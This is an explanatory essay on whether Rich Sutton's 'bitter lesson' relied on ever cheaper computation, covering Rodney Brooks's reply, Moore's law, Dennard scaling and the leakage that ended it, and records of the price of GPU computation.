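# The bitter lesson's reliance on ever cheaper computation, and the objection that Moore's law was ending

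## What the essay said about cheap computation, and what Rodney Brooks answered

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that improve with more computation eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta known for his work on reinforcement learning (programs that learn from rewards by trial and error), set it out in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, dated 13 March 2019. Computation, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations a system performs, for instance to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations), and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second.

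Sutton also expected the supply of computation to keep growing because its price falls exponentially. Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, answered that the hardware trend behind the falling price was coming to an end. AI companies still went on to use vastly more computation, partly by buying specialized chips and partly by spending far more money. It is therefore unclear how much Sutton's thesis depended on the falling price.

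### Where cost enters the argument

Sutton thinks researchers mostly work as if their computers will never get more powerful. On that assumption, the sensible way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task, such as which chess positions are strong or how the vocal tract shapes speech. This works, and researchers enjoy it, but the gains level off, and the hand-made parts complicate the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Meanwhile, computers become far more powerful, and somebody with a simpler method overtakes them.

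The plainer method is usually search (trying out a great many possibilities) or learning (adjusting the program using data or its own play). Sutton's examples are chess, where massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; Go, where much the same happened about twenty years later; speech recognition, where statistical models beat hand-coded knowledge of words and phonemes in a 1970s competition; and computer vision.

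Sutton's argument depends on growth in the available computation. He concedes that if computation were constant, "leveraging human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance". In the essay's second sentence, he says the ultimate reason for the lesson is Moore's law, or more precisely its "generalization of continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation".

The correction matters. Moore's law, strictly, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor doubles about every two years. It is about components, and a transistor is not yet a calculation. People have run the two together for a long time. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) complains that much of the popular press came to use "Moore's law" for a bundle of separate trends, of which the growing number of transistors per dollar was only one. Sutton himself had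 used the name for a price trend years before the essay. In the slides of an earlier talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the label "Moore's law" on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and glossed it as computer power per $1,000 doubling every 18 months. (The slides have an early version of the lesson too. Designing a mind from our intuitions about how we think appeals more in the short run, Sutton told his audience, while designing only general principles and leaving the rest to computation and data succeeds in the long run.)

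Sutton mentions Moore's law again in the essay's passage on speech, this time without correcting the term. He writes that the years researchers had spent building in their own ways of thinking proved a waste once Moore's law had made massive computation available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Beating the phoneme experts therefore took both cheap computation and a method that could use it.

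Sutton's premise also includes a timescale, with massively more computation becoming available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". If the power of a $1,000 computer doubles every 18 months, it grows about tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten. A doctoral student who spends five years hand-crafting a vision system can then expect a rival to have ten times the computation for the same price. If doubling takes twenty years, the rival's advantage after five years is 19 percent. Growth is exponential at either rate, but only the faster one would give the student a reason to change plans.

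### Dollars times operations per dollar

A simple identity keeps the later evidence in order:

computation used = dollars spent × operations per dollar

It is true by definition. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures computing resources in nearly the same way, by multiplying FLOP/s per dollar by a year's investment in computing and by the fraction of the total that goes to AI. Sutton's stated premise concerns only the operations per dollar, and his essay doesn't discuss the size of anyone's budget.

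Suppose a company has $1 million for a training run (the single long calculation that produces a model) and a dollar currently buys 10^17 operations, both round numbers for illustration. The company can perform 10^23 operations, but it wants ten times as many.

| What changes | Dollars spent | Operations per dollar | Computation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $1 million | 10^17 | 10^23 |
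| Price only | $1 million | 10^18 | 10^24 |
| Budget only | $10 million | 10^17 | 10^24 |
| Both | $2.5 million | 4 × 10^17 | 10^24 |

The same method trained on the same data would give an equally good model in each of the last three rows. But after six tenfold increases in computation, the run still costs $1 million if they all came from lower prices, and $1 trillion if they all came from a larger budget. Prices can keep falling for as long as engineers keep finding improvements, while the budget is eventually limited by the size of the company, and then of the economy.

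Operations per dollar can also rise for reasons that have little to do with Moore's law. An accelerator is a chip built for a narrow class of calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), for example, quickly multiply matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Hooker (2020) notes in *The Hardware Lottery* that Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later another group solved the same task with two such cores and four GPUs. The second group needed far fewer processors because its hardware suited the calculation, not because chips had become thousands of times denser in a year.

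The identity counts operations but doesn't measure what people achieve with them. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the network whose victory in a 2012 competition set off the current wave of deep learning, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated the gain from Moore's law over the same period at 11 times. A slowdown in hardware therefore need not slow results equally, though whether better algorithms support or weaken Sutton's argument is a separate dispute.

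### Three readings of the premise

People who argue about whether the end of Moore's law would undo the bitter lesson often have different claims in mind, and there are at least three such claims.

On the price reading, which is the most literal, computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Price records would show this to be false if inflation-adjusted operations per dollar stopped rising, or rose so slowly that a decade made little difference. Ever larger training runs would not show it to be true, because larger budgets could account for all of them.

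On the availability reading, Sutton claims only that more computation becomes available, for whatever reason. His sentence about the typical research project fits this reading well, because he writes that the computation "inevitably becomes available" without saying who pays. Flat prices alone would not refute the claim, but it would be refuted if the amount of computation in the largest AI systems levelled off, presumably because prices had stalled and investors had also become unwilling to keep spending more. The word "inevitably" is awkward on this reading, because a price trend that has run for half a century gives it some support, but a series of decisions by a handful of corporate boards gives it much less.

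The conditional reading is that general methods win if more computation becomes available. A critic could not refute this with facts about chips or budgets, but would need a field in which computation grew by several orders of magnitude while methods full of human knowledge kept their lead and kept improving. The essay also gives this reading good support, because none of the four historical observations on which Sutton bases the lesson involves the price of computation. He lists them near the end: researchers build knowledge in, this helps at first, it later plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

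Falling back on the conditional reading leaves a working researcher without advice, because whether to bet on scale depends on how much computation is coming and when. Michael Nielsen makes this point in rough notes on the essay, asking whether "ultimately" means five years, twenty or a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that in 1997 a self-taught system like DeepMind's AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it also judged them by some 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. If Nielsen is right, a researcher who followed the lesson in 1997 would have kept losing for two decades before it proved correct.

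Sutton seems to have held all three claims, each following from the one before: prices fall, so computation becomes available, so general methods win. Brooks disputed the first claim, that prices would keep falling.

### Brooks's reply

Brooks (2019) answered on 19 March with six objections in *A Better Lesson*. The first three are about built-in structure. He argues that image-recognition networks already contain human design, that they lack other things people know, such as that stop signs are red, and that people must choose their architecture and training, so the human work has moved elsewhere. The other three objections are about cost.

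In point 4, Brooks says that a network may need millions or billions of examples to learn what people learn from a handful. He considers it worse that only very large companies with very large budgets can supply the computation many networks require. He calls this "not a sustainable model" because it puts AI research beyond individuals and even large university departments. He adds that for some problems the power used in training already leaves a significant carbon footprint.

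In terms of the identity, Brooks's complaint is about dollars spent. He does not deny that somebody is buying the computation, so the complaint does not contradict the availability reading, at least for as long as the companies keep paying. It does weaken the price reading. If falling prices alone had caused the growth in computation, a university department with a steady budget would have kept pace with the leading systems. Its exclusion is evidence that rising budgets caused a good part of that growth.

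In point 5, on Moore's law, Brooks says some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for the amount of computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Over five years, computation would grow 32-fold at the first rate but only 19 percent at the second. He adds that Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, broke down in 2006, so machines now draw more power as they perform better. His example is the self-driving car, which needs about 2,500 watts for its computation, while a human brain needs 20. He concludes that many small robots cannot supply enough power even to run a trained network, let alone train one on board, and that Sutton's advice would make this problem worse.

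Brooks doesn't name the architects or the measurement, and his figure is for computation per chip, whereas Sutton wrote about cost per unit of computation. These can change at different rates. If chips stopped getting faster but halved in price every two years, computation would still get exponentially cheaper, and a buyer could wire more chips together. So even if the twenty-year figure is right, judging Sutton's claim about cost also requires evidence about chip prices. The power argument is more relevant to cost, since electricity is part of the price of every operation. But the car is a slightly odd example, because a robot is limited by the watts it can carry, while a data center that trains a model has different limits.

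One reader commented under the post that shorter training times might offset the roughly 100-fold difference in power. People take around 10,000 hours to master something and a network trains in hours or days, so the total energy could be similar. Brooks replied that 10,000 hours is what it takes to become an expert pianist or programmer, and that children pick up many concepts in seconds for which some deep learning systems need millions of examples. Neither mentioned that the car's computers still use 2,500 watts after training is over.

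In point 6 Brooks anticipates the obvious reply, that specialized chips could help. Computer architects were already designing chips to run trained networks on much less power. Brooks sees two drawbacks. Such a chip locks the hardware to a particular network structure, so every new machine-learning problem will need new hardware. It also takes skilled people to work out which shortcuts leave the results unchanged, so this again only shifts where human ingenuity is needed. Brooks was writing about chips that run trained models. How far his objection applies to chips that train models depends on how specialized those chips are, and a chip that multiplies matrices quickly can serve many different networks.

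Brooks's own "better lesson" is that researchers should count the "total cost of any solution", including human ingenuity and carbon. Sutton considers only the price of computation, which is falling, but Brooks suspects that savings in one place lead to higher costs elsewhere.

### What Brooks had granted in 2017

Two years earlier, Brooks had written about the hardware at much greater length, and more cheerfully, in *The End of Moore's Law*. He argued that Moore's law in its classical sense was over because of how digital circuits work. A circuit element only has to register yes or no, which Brooks compares to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Engineers can halve the pile repeatedly and still answer the question, until they are down to one grain. The industry then expected features five nanometers across by about 2021, which would make a component only about 20 silicon atoms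 wide.

Brooks expected the end of Moore's law to free computer architects to try new ideas and bring "a golden new era of computer architecture". While ordinary processors doubled in power on schedule, he argued, unusual designs could not compete. His examples were the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, two experiments that grew out of his own laboratory at MIT. Conventional computers soon caught up with them, and software could imitate their special features. He counted GPUs and Google's TPUs among the early signs of the new era.

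This history is oddly similar to Sutton's. In both, a clever specialized design wins for a while, then loses to a general one that has benefited from the falling cost of computation. Brooks thought that specialized hardware would become worthwhile again once that cost stopped falling. By the same reasoning, hand-built knowledge in software should become worthwhile again too. That is the strongest case against the bitter lesson in his writings, though he did not put it that way in 2019.

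In the 2017 essay, Brooks also concedes that the number of calculations per second that a constant dollar buys is still growing exponentially. He reproduces a chart of this measure since the 1940s, which the investor Steve Jurvetson updated from one by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The last two points are GPUs. Brooks objects that the chart shifts from measuring general-purpose computers to measuring chips that excel at a few kinds of work, and he calls this "a bit of a sleight of hand".

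That is a fair point about Moore's law, but it has less force against Sutton, because the quantity he named when he corrected himself is very close to calculations per dollar. If the trend is measured by price, Brooks had conceded in 2017 that it was continuing, at least for calculations that suit a GPU. He also remarked that neural networks happen to suit GPUs perfectly.

### Other replies of 2019 and 2020

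Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), published four days after Brooks's post, disputes the purpose of AI research rather than its cost. It argues that chess was supposed to be a test of human-like intelligence and that researchers mistook the test for the goal. *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), a KDnuggets survey of the debate for data-science readers, also credits Bailey with an objection to financial and energy costs, but her post contains none. The survey raises cost concerns of its own. It estimates that training OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, used over 1.1 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average American home uses in 92 years. As a counterexample, it notes that DeepMind's game-playing programs grew more capable with each version while needing less computation. MuZero trained on four to five times fewer TPUs than AlphaZero,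 in part because the hardware had improved.

*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post from July 2020, addresses the cost premise most directly. It points out that computation in AI had been growing much faster than Moore's law because rich companies were paying for it. It argues that these companies were using up a "hardware overhang", meaning that computers had long been powerful enough for deep learning but researchers had lacked the right kind of network. A company of Google's size could have afforded AlexNet in the 1990s or early 2000s if anyone had known how to build it. Once the overhang was used up, growth in computation would fall back to the pace of Moore's law, which was itself slowing, and progress would come more slowly and depend more on new algorithms. The post allowed for at least another couple of years of large breakthroughs before that. In terms of the identity, it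 predicts that dollars spent would stop rising quickly, but it offers no particular evidence about how much the companies were prepared to spend.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) raised a similar concern in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, based on the historical record. For decades, they write, computing power per dollar grew about as fast as computing power per chip, and neural networks grew along with both, so the cost of running a leading model stayed roughly stable. This fits Sutton's premise that falling prices make more computation available. From 2012 to 2019, however, the computation in leading systems rose about tenfold a year, much faster than chips improved, and much of the increase came from running more machines for longer. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days in 2012, while NoisyStudent, an image-recognition system of 2019, took about 1,000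 TPUs for six days. When growth comes from adding machines, cost rises roughly in step with computation, and Thompson and colleagues judged that this would quickly become unsustainable. They don't discuss Sutton, but if they are right, falling prices had already stopped explaining most of the growth in computation by the time he published his essay.

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, cites Sutton as one side of an open debate about whether future algorithms will still look like deep neural networks. With Moore's law ending, she writes, "we are not guaranteed more compute, hardware will have to earn it". A new generation of chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so companies build only for uses they are already sure of. Her claim is milder than Brooks's and harder to dismiss, because accepting it would only require Sutton to drop the word "inevitably".

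Nielsen, under the heading "Isn't Moore's Law over?", takes a view closer to Sutton's. He expects Moore's law to decline gradually over several decades, and the bitter lesson to lose force along with it. Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert, guesses that computational power per unit cost may still grow by a factor of a million, through better dedicated hardware, chips that extend into the third dimension, and remaining improvements in manufacturing. That is a bold guess, because a factor of a million is about 20 doublings. Achieving them in thirty years would take one doubling every 18 months, the same pace as on Sutton's old slide, with almost no slowdown.

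Nielsen adds that although only a few organizations at the time would pay more than a few thousand dollars to train a network, many may become willing to pay millions. He notes that this isn't strictly relevant to an argument about cost per unit, but that in practice it would help Sutton's case.

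## Device physics: why chips got cheaper and why that slowed

Brooks's fifth objection combines two trends, Moore's law and Dennard scaling. Most discussions of "the end of Moore's law" conflate at least four quantities. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimeter of silicon. Clock speed is the number of steps a chip takes per second. Energy per operation is the electrical energy one calculation uses. Cost per transistor is what a manufacturer pays to make one. For decades all four improved together, so few people outside the industry had much reason to distinguish them.

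A rough formula shows how they affect the cost of computation:

cost of one operation = (cost per transistor × transistors per arithmetic unit) ÷ (clock speed × working life in seconds) + energy per operation × price of electricity

An arithmetic unit here is a circuit that performs one operation per clock cycle. The formula does not include transistor density. Packing transistors more tightly makes computation cheaper only because it has usually made each transistor cheaper and faster and reduced the energy it uses. So density could in principle keep rising while computation got no cheaper.

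### Moore's argument was about cost

Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article behind Moore's law. Moore started from manufacturing costs. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold ten components or twenty, so in simple circuits doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But a larger circuit has more places for a fault, and beyond some size the growing share of rejects outweighs the saving. At any given time, therefore, there is a circuit size that gives the lowest cost per component.

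As a simplified example, which is not Moore's, suppose each component works with probability 0.98 and one failure ruins the circuit. The cost per working component is then proportional to 1/(n × 0.98ⁿ), where n is the number of components in the circuit. This cost is lowest at about 50 components, even though only 36 percent of such circuits work. The cost per working component is 21 percent higher at 25 components and 37 percent higher at 100. If engineers raise the probability to 0.999, the cheapest size becomes about 1,000 components.

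In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he extended the trend to 65,000 components in 1975. He had drawn his line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, as Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) recount in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*. In his 1975 analysis, he attributed a substantial part of the growth to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning improvements beyond making components smaller.

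Sutton's description of Moore's law as a falling cost is closer to Moore's 1965 article than treating the law purely as a count of transistors. Moore also hinted at why cheap components would make calculations cheap. He asked whether tens of thousands of components on one chip would overheat, and thought they would not, because smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit area.

### Dennard scaling, step by step

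Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the rule nine years later. A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. The voltage on its gate, an electrode that a thin insulating layer separates from the silicon, either lets current flow or stops it. Each switch charges or discharges the gate, which behaves as a small capacitor. If C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of switches per second, the power is

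P = C × V² × f

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and divide the voltage by k too. (They also multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k.) Voltage and distance fall together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and electrons move through it at the same speed as before. The rest follows:

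1. The transistor's area falls by k², so k² times as many fit in the same space.
2. Capacitance is proportional to gate area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
3. The time needed to charge the gate is V × C ÷ I, where I is the current. All three fall by k, so the time falls by k and the clock can run k times faster.
4. Power per transistor changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k².
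5. There are k² times as many transistors per unit area, each using 1/k² of the power, so power per unit area does not change.

Shrinking a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4 roughly halves its area, the usual goal for one generation of chips. The table shows the results of applying the rule with that factor, first as the rule stands and then with the voltage held fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | With k = 1.4 | Voltage fixed | With k = 1.4 |
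|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 | k² | 1.96 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | k | 1.4 | k | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch (C × V²) | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | k² | 1.96 |

With falling voltage, a square millimeter of silicon performs 2.7 times as many switches per second (1.96 × 1.4) without getting any hotter. Dennard and colleagues checked this by building transistors of two sizes that differed by a factor of five (k = 5). The current and voltage curves of the small ones closely matched those of the large ones divided by five. They also noticed that wires scale less well. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a shrunken wire as it did before, even though the transistors at either end are faster.

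Three decades later, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, calculated what happens if voltage stays fixed while clock speed still rises by a factor of k. Power per unit area nearly doubles with each generation. After five generations it would be 29 times higher, and no ordinary fan could cool the chip.

If a designer instead keeps the voltage, area and total power fixed, the number of switches per second can grow only as fast as the energy per switch falls. It then grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.7. If a generation lasts two years, the doubling time rises from about 1.4 years to about four. That is a serious slowdown, but four years is still much shorter than Brooks's figure of twenty.

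### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above that threshold, so engineers who wanted to lower the supply voltage also had to lower the threshold. But a little current leaks through a transistor even when its gate voltage is below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of growth depends on temperature, and making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it.

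The 1974 paper already warned about this leakage. It considered dividing the absolute temperature by k as well. For k = 1.4, a chip designed for room temperature would then have to run at about −59 °C after a single generation. The paper rejected the idea because electrons move more easily through cold silicon, which would upset the other scaling relations. It concluded that designers would have to accept the leakage, which was then a worry mainly for memory chips.

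By the early 2000s, leakage was a worry across the industry. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculated that the best threshold for a simple 90-nanometer circuit running at one volt was 182 millivolts. Dividing that by 1.4 would lower it by 52 millivolts and roughly triple the leakage. A second division would bring the total increase to nearly eightfold, while Dennard's rule requires each transistor's power to fall by three quarters over the same two generations.

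Designers had no room for more leakage. Horowitz and colleagues explain that the best compromise already lets leakage reach about 30 percent of the power spent on switching, because a low threshold voltage makes transistors so much faster. From then on, lowering both the threshold and supply voltages would have raised the total power needed for a given performance, so the supply stayed at around one volt. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunneled through it.

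The rule had never held exactly. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at five volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with old equipment. Power density rose about 30-fold over the two decades that Horowitz and colleagues examined, mostly because designers doubled clock speeds each generation, when faster transistors alone would have raised them by a factor of 1.4. Part of the speed-up of the 1990s therefore came from using up spare cooling capacity and could not be repeated.

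### Cores instead of clocks

Clock speeds leveled off in about 2005. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes this mainly to power, because faster clocks needed more of it than was economically sensible. Manufacturers still had more transistors with every generation, and used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

Two units at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed on less power, because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. Dennard and colleagues projected in 2006 that two further generations, with a modest cut in voltage, would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each 32 percent faster, at the same total power. The chip would do 5.3 times the work, compared with 7.5 times under the original rule and about twice with the voltage held fixed. The projection was optimistic, because it assumed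 that manufacturers could make the thresholds of billions of transistors much more uniform. But it shows how much of Dennard scaling could, in theory, survive for work that divides neatly among processors.

Most software can't be divided neatly among cores. If a fraction s of a program must run in sequence, Amdahl's law says that N cores speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N). With just 1 percent of the work in sequence, 64 cores give a speed-up of 39, and the speed-up can't exceed 100 however many cores are added. Hennessy (2020), in slides for a talk on the future of processors, lists Amdahl's law as the end of the "easy" period of adding cores.

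Cores also produce heat, so some of a chip's circuits often have to stay switched off, a practice called dark silicon. Balaji, a climate scientist at Princeton, writes in *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) that often more than half of the chip's surface is idle. He summarizes the new situation as slower arithmetic but more of it. He considers this bad for conventional climate models, which already have trouble making good use of existing machines. Neural networks are well suited to it because their multiplications can run in parallel. If he is right, the end of Dennard scaling did less harm to the learning methods Sutton favors than to much other software, and it may have pushed some scientists toward those methods.

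The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard's rule, since the chips would eventually have melted. This is persuasive for the decades before 2005. After that, density kept rising for years even though the rule no longer held, because designers stopped raising clock speeds and accepted that part of the chip would have to be unpowered at any given time.

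### Where the twenty years came from

The architects whose figure Brooks repeated were very probably John Hennessy and David Patterson, who had been presenting it in lectures since 2018. Six months before Brooks's post, Patterson told a conference in San Jose that single-program performance had grown by only 3 percent in the previous year, "so it's doubling every 20 years". Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018) reproduces the remark from IEEE Spectrum. (At exactly 3 percent a year, doubling takes 23 years.)

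The number comes from a long series by Hennessy and Patterson, which plots each year's highest processor score on SPECint, a standard set of ordinary programs that do things like compile code, compress files and play chess. Annual growth was 22 percent in the early 1980s and 52 percent from the mid-1980s until shortly after 2000. It then fell to 23 percent, 12 percent and finally 3 percent.

The series measures how fast one ordinary program runs on the best general-purpose processor available, which is a good measure of what a person notices after buying a new laptop. It does not measure transistor count, the total arithmetic all the cores can perform, or price, and it leaves out GPUs. Brooks described it as the "amount of computation on a single chip", which is a much broader quantity. Doubling the number of cores doubles the arithmetic a chip can do but may not change its single-program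 score. His starting doubling time of one year is also too short for the series, in which performance took about a year and a half to double even in the best period.

One Slashdot reader accused Patterson of intellectual dishonesty for talking as if single programs never ran in parallel. That seems unfair. Patterson cited the slowdown to persuade engineers to design new kinds of chip, because waiting for the old kind to get faster no longer worked. The people behind the twenty-year figure expected specialized hardware to improve faster than that, so the figure is very weak evidence about the cost of training a neural network.

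Another number from Patterson's talk supports Brooks better. Patterson said the industry was by then a factor of 15 behind Moore's law, measured by the number of transistors on Intel's processors, which is the quantity the law describes. That is almost four doublings, or nearly eight years of delay at one doubling every two years.

### How much smaller transistors can get

In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing, tried to calculate when GPUs would stop improving. *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores account for nearly all the differences in their speed. The model extends both trends into the future and sets a limit on each.

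The limit on transistor size is about 0.7 nanometers, roughly the scale of a silicon atom, though the model gives most of the probability to somewhat larger values, up to 3 nanometers. The limit on cores comes from the number of transistors each one needs. Every GPU in the data has at least about 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning need at least 2.4 million. Epoch AI ran the projection 1,000 times with different values for the limits. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030, designers keep adding cores until 2033, and then performance stays flat. Most of the probability for when the plateau begins falls between 2027 and 2035.

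The predicted ceiling is between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU for 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 3090 reached about 3.5 × 10^13 in 2020, so this estimate left room for only about a 3- to 30-fold improvement. A chip at the ceiling would perform about 10^22 to 10^23 operations in three years of constant use. Epoch AI gives that range as operations per dollar, apparently without dividing by the price of the chip, so it is unsuitable as a price forecast.

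The model assumes a plateau and estimates only its date and height, because nothing else in the equations can improve once both features reach their limits. Epoch AI lists most of what the model leaves out, including chips with several layers of circuits, cores that need fewer transistors than any so far, and devices other than today's transistors. Other omissions make the forecast too optimistic, because the model treats heat only indirectly and assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their old pace right up to the limit. The most important omission for AI is tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices. They do most of the work in training, but the predicted ceiling applies only to a GPU's general arithmetic.

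Other estimates vary widely with what the forecaster counts. Epoch AI cites one from 2021, based on density alone, in which density could increase 20- to 100-fold. The higher figure depends on whether manufacturers can stack layers of circuits without losing too much to wiring and power delivery. Epoch AI also cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate that the price of computation will level off only after a millionfold fall, which also includes gains from specialized hardware and economic efficiencies.

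### Where scaling stands

Progress in density has since been slow. At the end of 2025 the densest chips on sale had about 35 percent more transistors per square millimeter than the densest of late 2021. At Moore's two-year pace, density would have quadrupled. The comparison slightly overstates the slowdown, because the earlier chip, Apple's M1, was ahead of the trend and because products from TSMC's next manufacturing process, called 2-nanometer, were about to appear. Even a large gain in density from that process would leave the industry well behind Moore's pace.

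Memory is improving even more slowly. Static memory (SRAM) sits on the same chip as the arithmetic units and holds the numbers they are about to use. TSMC and Intel expect their newest processes to store about 38 megabits per square millimeter, less than 20 percent more than before. DRAM, which sits on separate chips, doubles in density about once a decade. This matters for AI because adding arithmetic units is of limited use if the numbers cannot reach them, and moving numbers takes far more energy than calculating with them. Fetching data from even a small on-chip memory takes about 200 times the energy of adding two 32-bit integers.

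The industry's own forecast has slipped too. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems once predicted that manufacturers would draw lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nanometers in 2028. It now predicts 8 nanometers in 2033 and 7 in 2034. The roadmap attributes part of the delay to other advances that reduce the need for finer lines. Engineers can now route power through the back of a chip, which frees space on the front, and they can join several chips in one package. The industry has postponed difficult steps before because cheaper methods worked, so a later date doesn't by itself show whether engineers are stuck or have found something easier to do first.

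Brooks was right about density, and the years since 2019 have strengthened his case. These measurements leave two terms in the cost formula open. One is the number of transistors an arithmetic unit needs. A general-purpose processor devotes much of its silicon to predicting the next instruction and keeping recent data nearby, while a chip that only multiplies matrices can use far more of its area for multiplication. In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues observed that specialized hardware avoids much of this overhead, and that reformulating a problem to require less computation can change the power it needs by orders of magnitude.

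The other is the cost per transistor. Hennessy's slides show it falling more slowly. Hennessy also points out that a transistor costs money even when it sits unused, so dark silicon wastes money as well as space. But the price a customer pays for a chip can differ widely from the cost of making it. A designer with few competitors can charge several times the manufacturing cost, and a price war can wipe out that margin in a year, even though the transistors in the chip stay the same.

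## Price records: what a dollar of computation has bought

Sutton's premise concerns what researchers pay for computation, so price records test it most directly. Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and the price reading of the bitter lesson requires it to keep growing exponentially at a useful rate. Several groups have compiled price records, but their doubling times for price-performance differ by more than a factor of three, mostly because the groups measured different things.

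### Choices behind a price-performance series

The calculation divides a chip's speed by its price. A chip that costs $10,000 and performs 10^14 floating-point operations per second delivers 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The difficult part is deciding which speed and which price to use.

Manufacturers publish a peak speed, which a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. The units are actually idle much of the time because the numbers they need haven't arrived from memory or from other chips. A growth rate calculated from peak speeds is still about right if the idle fraction stays the same, but it overstates the growth users get if newer chips are idle more of the time.

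The number format (how many bits represent each number) can matter even more. A chip may do twice as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak 32-bit speed for every chip, which makes old and new chips comparable but misses the gains from the shorter formats that most AI training now uses. A series that always uses the fastest format available will jump whenever designers add a shorter one, whether or not anyone can train a good model with it.

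Prices are harder to measure than speeds. Big customers negotiate, so few of them may pay the list price, and many users rent instead of buying. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 buyers paid about $26,000 for Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of the previous two years. Over four years of constant use, that comes to 74 cents an hour. The rent on a one-year contract was about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The difference has to cover the rest of the server, the network, the building, electricity, interest and profit. A series based on purchase prices leaves all of this out, while one based on rents includes it but also moves with demand, even when the hardware stays the same.

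The result also depends on which chips are counted. The best chip on sale shows how much computation a well-informed buyer could get for a dollar, while the average purchase shows how much buyers actually got. Adjusting for inflation makes less difference over a few years. Epoch AI's latest series grows by 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent without the adjustment.

### The evidence in 2019

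The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which starts with clerks calculating by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. The fast growth therefore began with relays and vacuum tubes, years before anyone made an integrated circuit. This supports Sutton's reference to a "generalization" of Moore's law, because the price of computation was falling before Moore's law existed.

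*Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), by the research group AI Impacts, found that the amount of computation a dollar bought on the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the previous quarter century. In March 2019, this study would have supported Brooks's objection to Sutton's premise.

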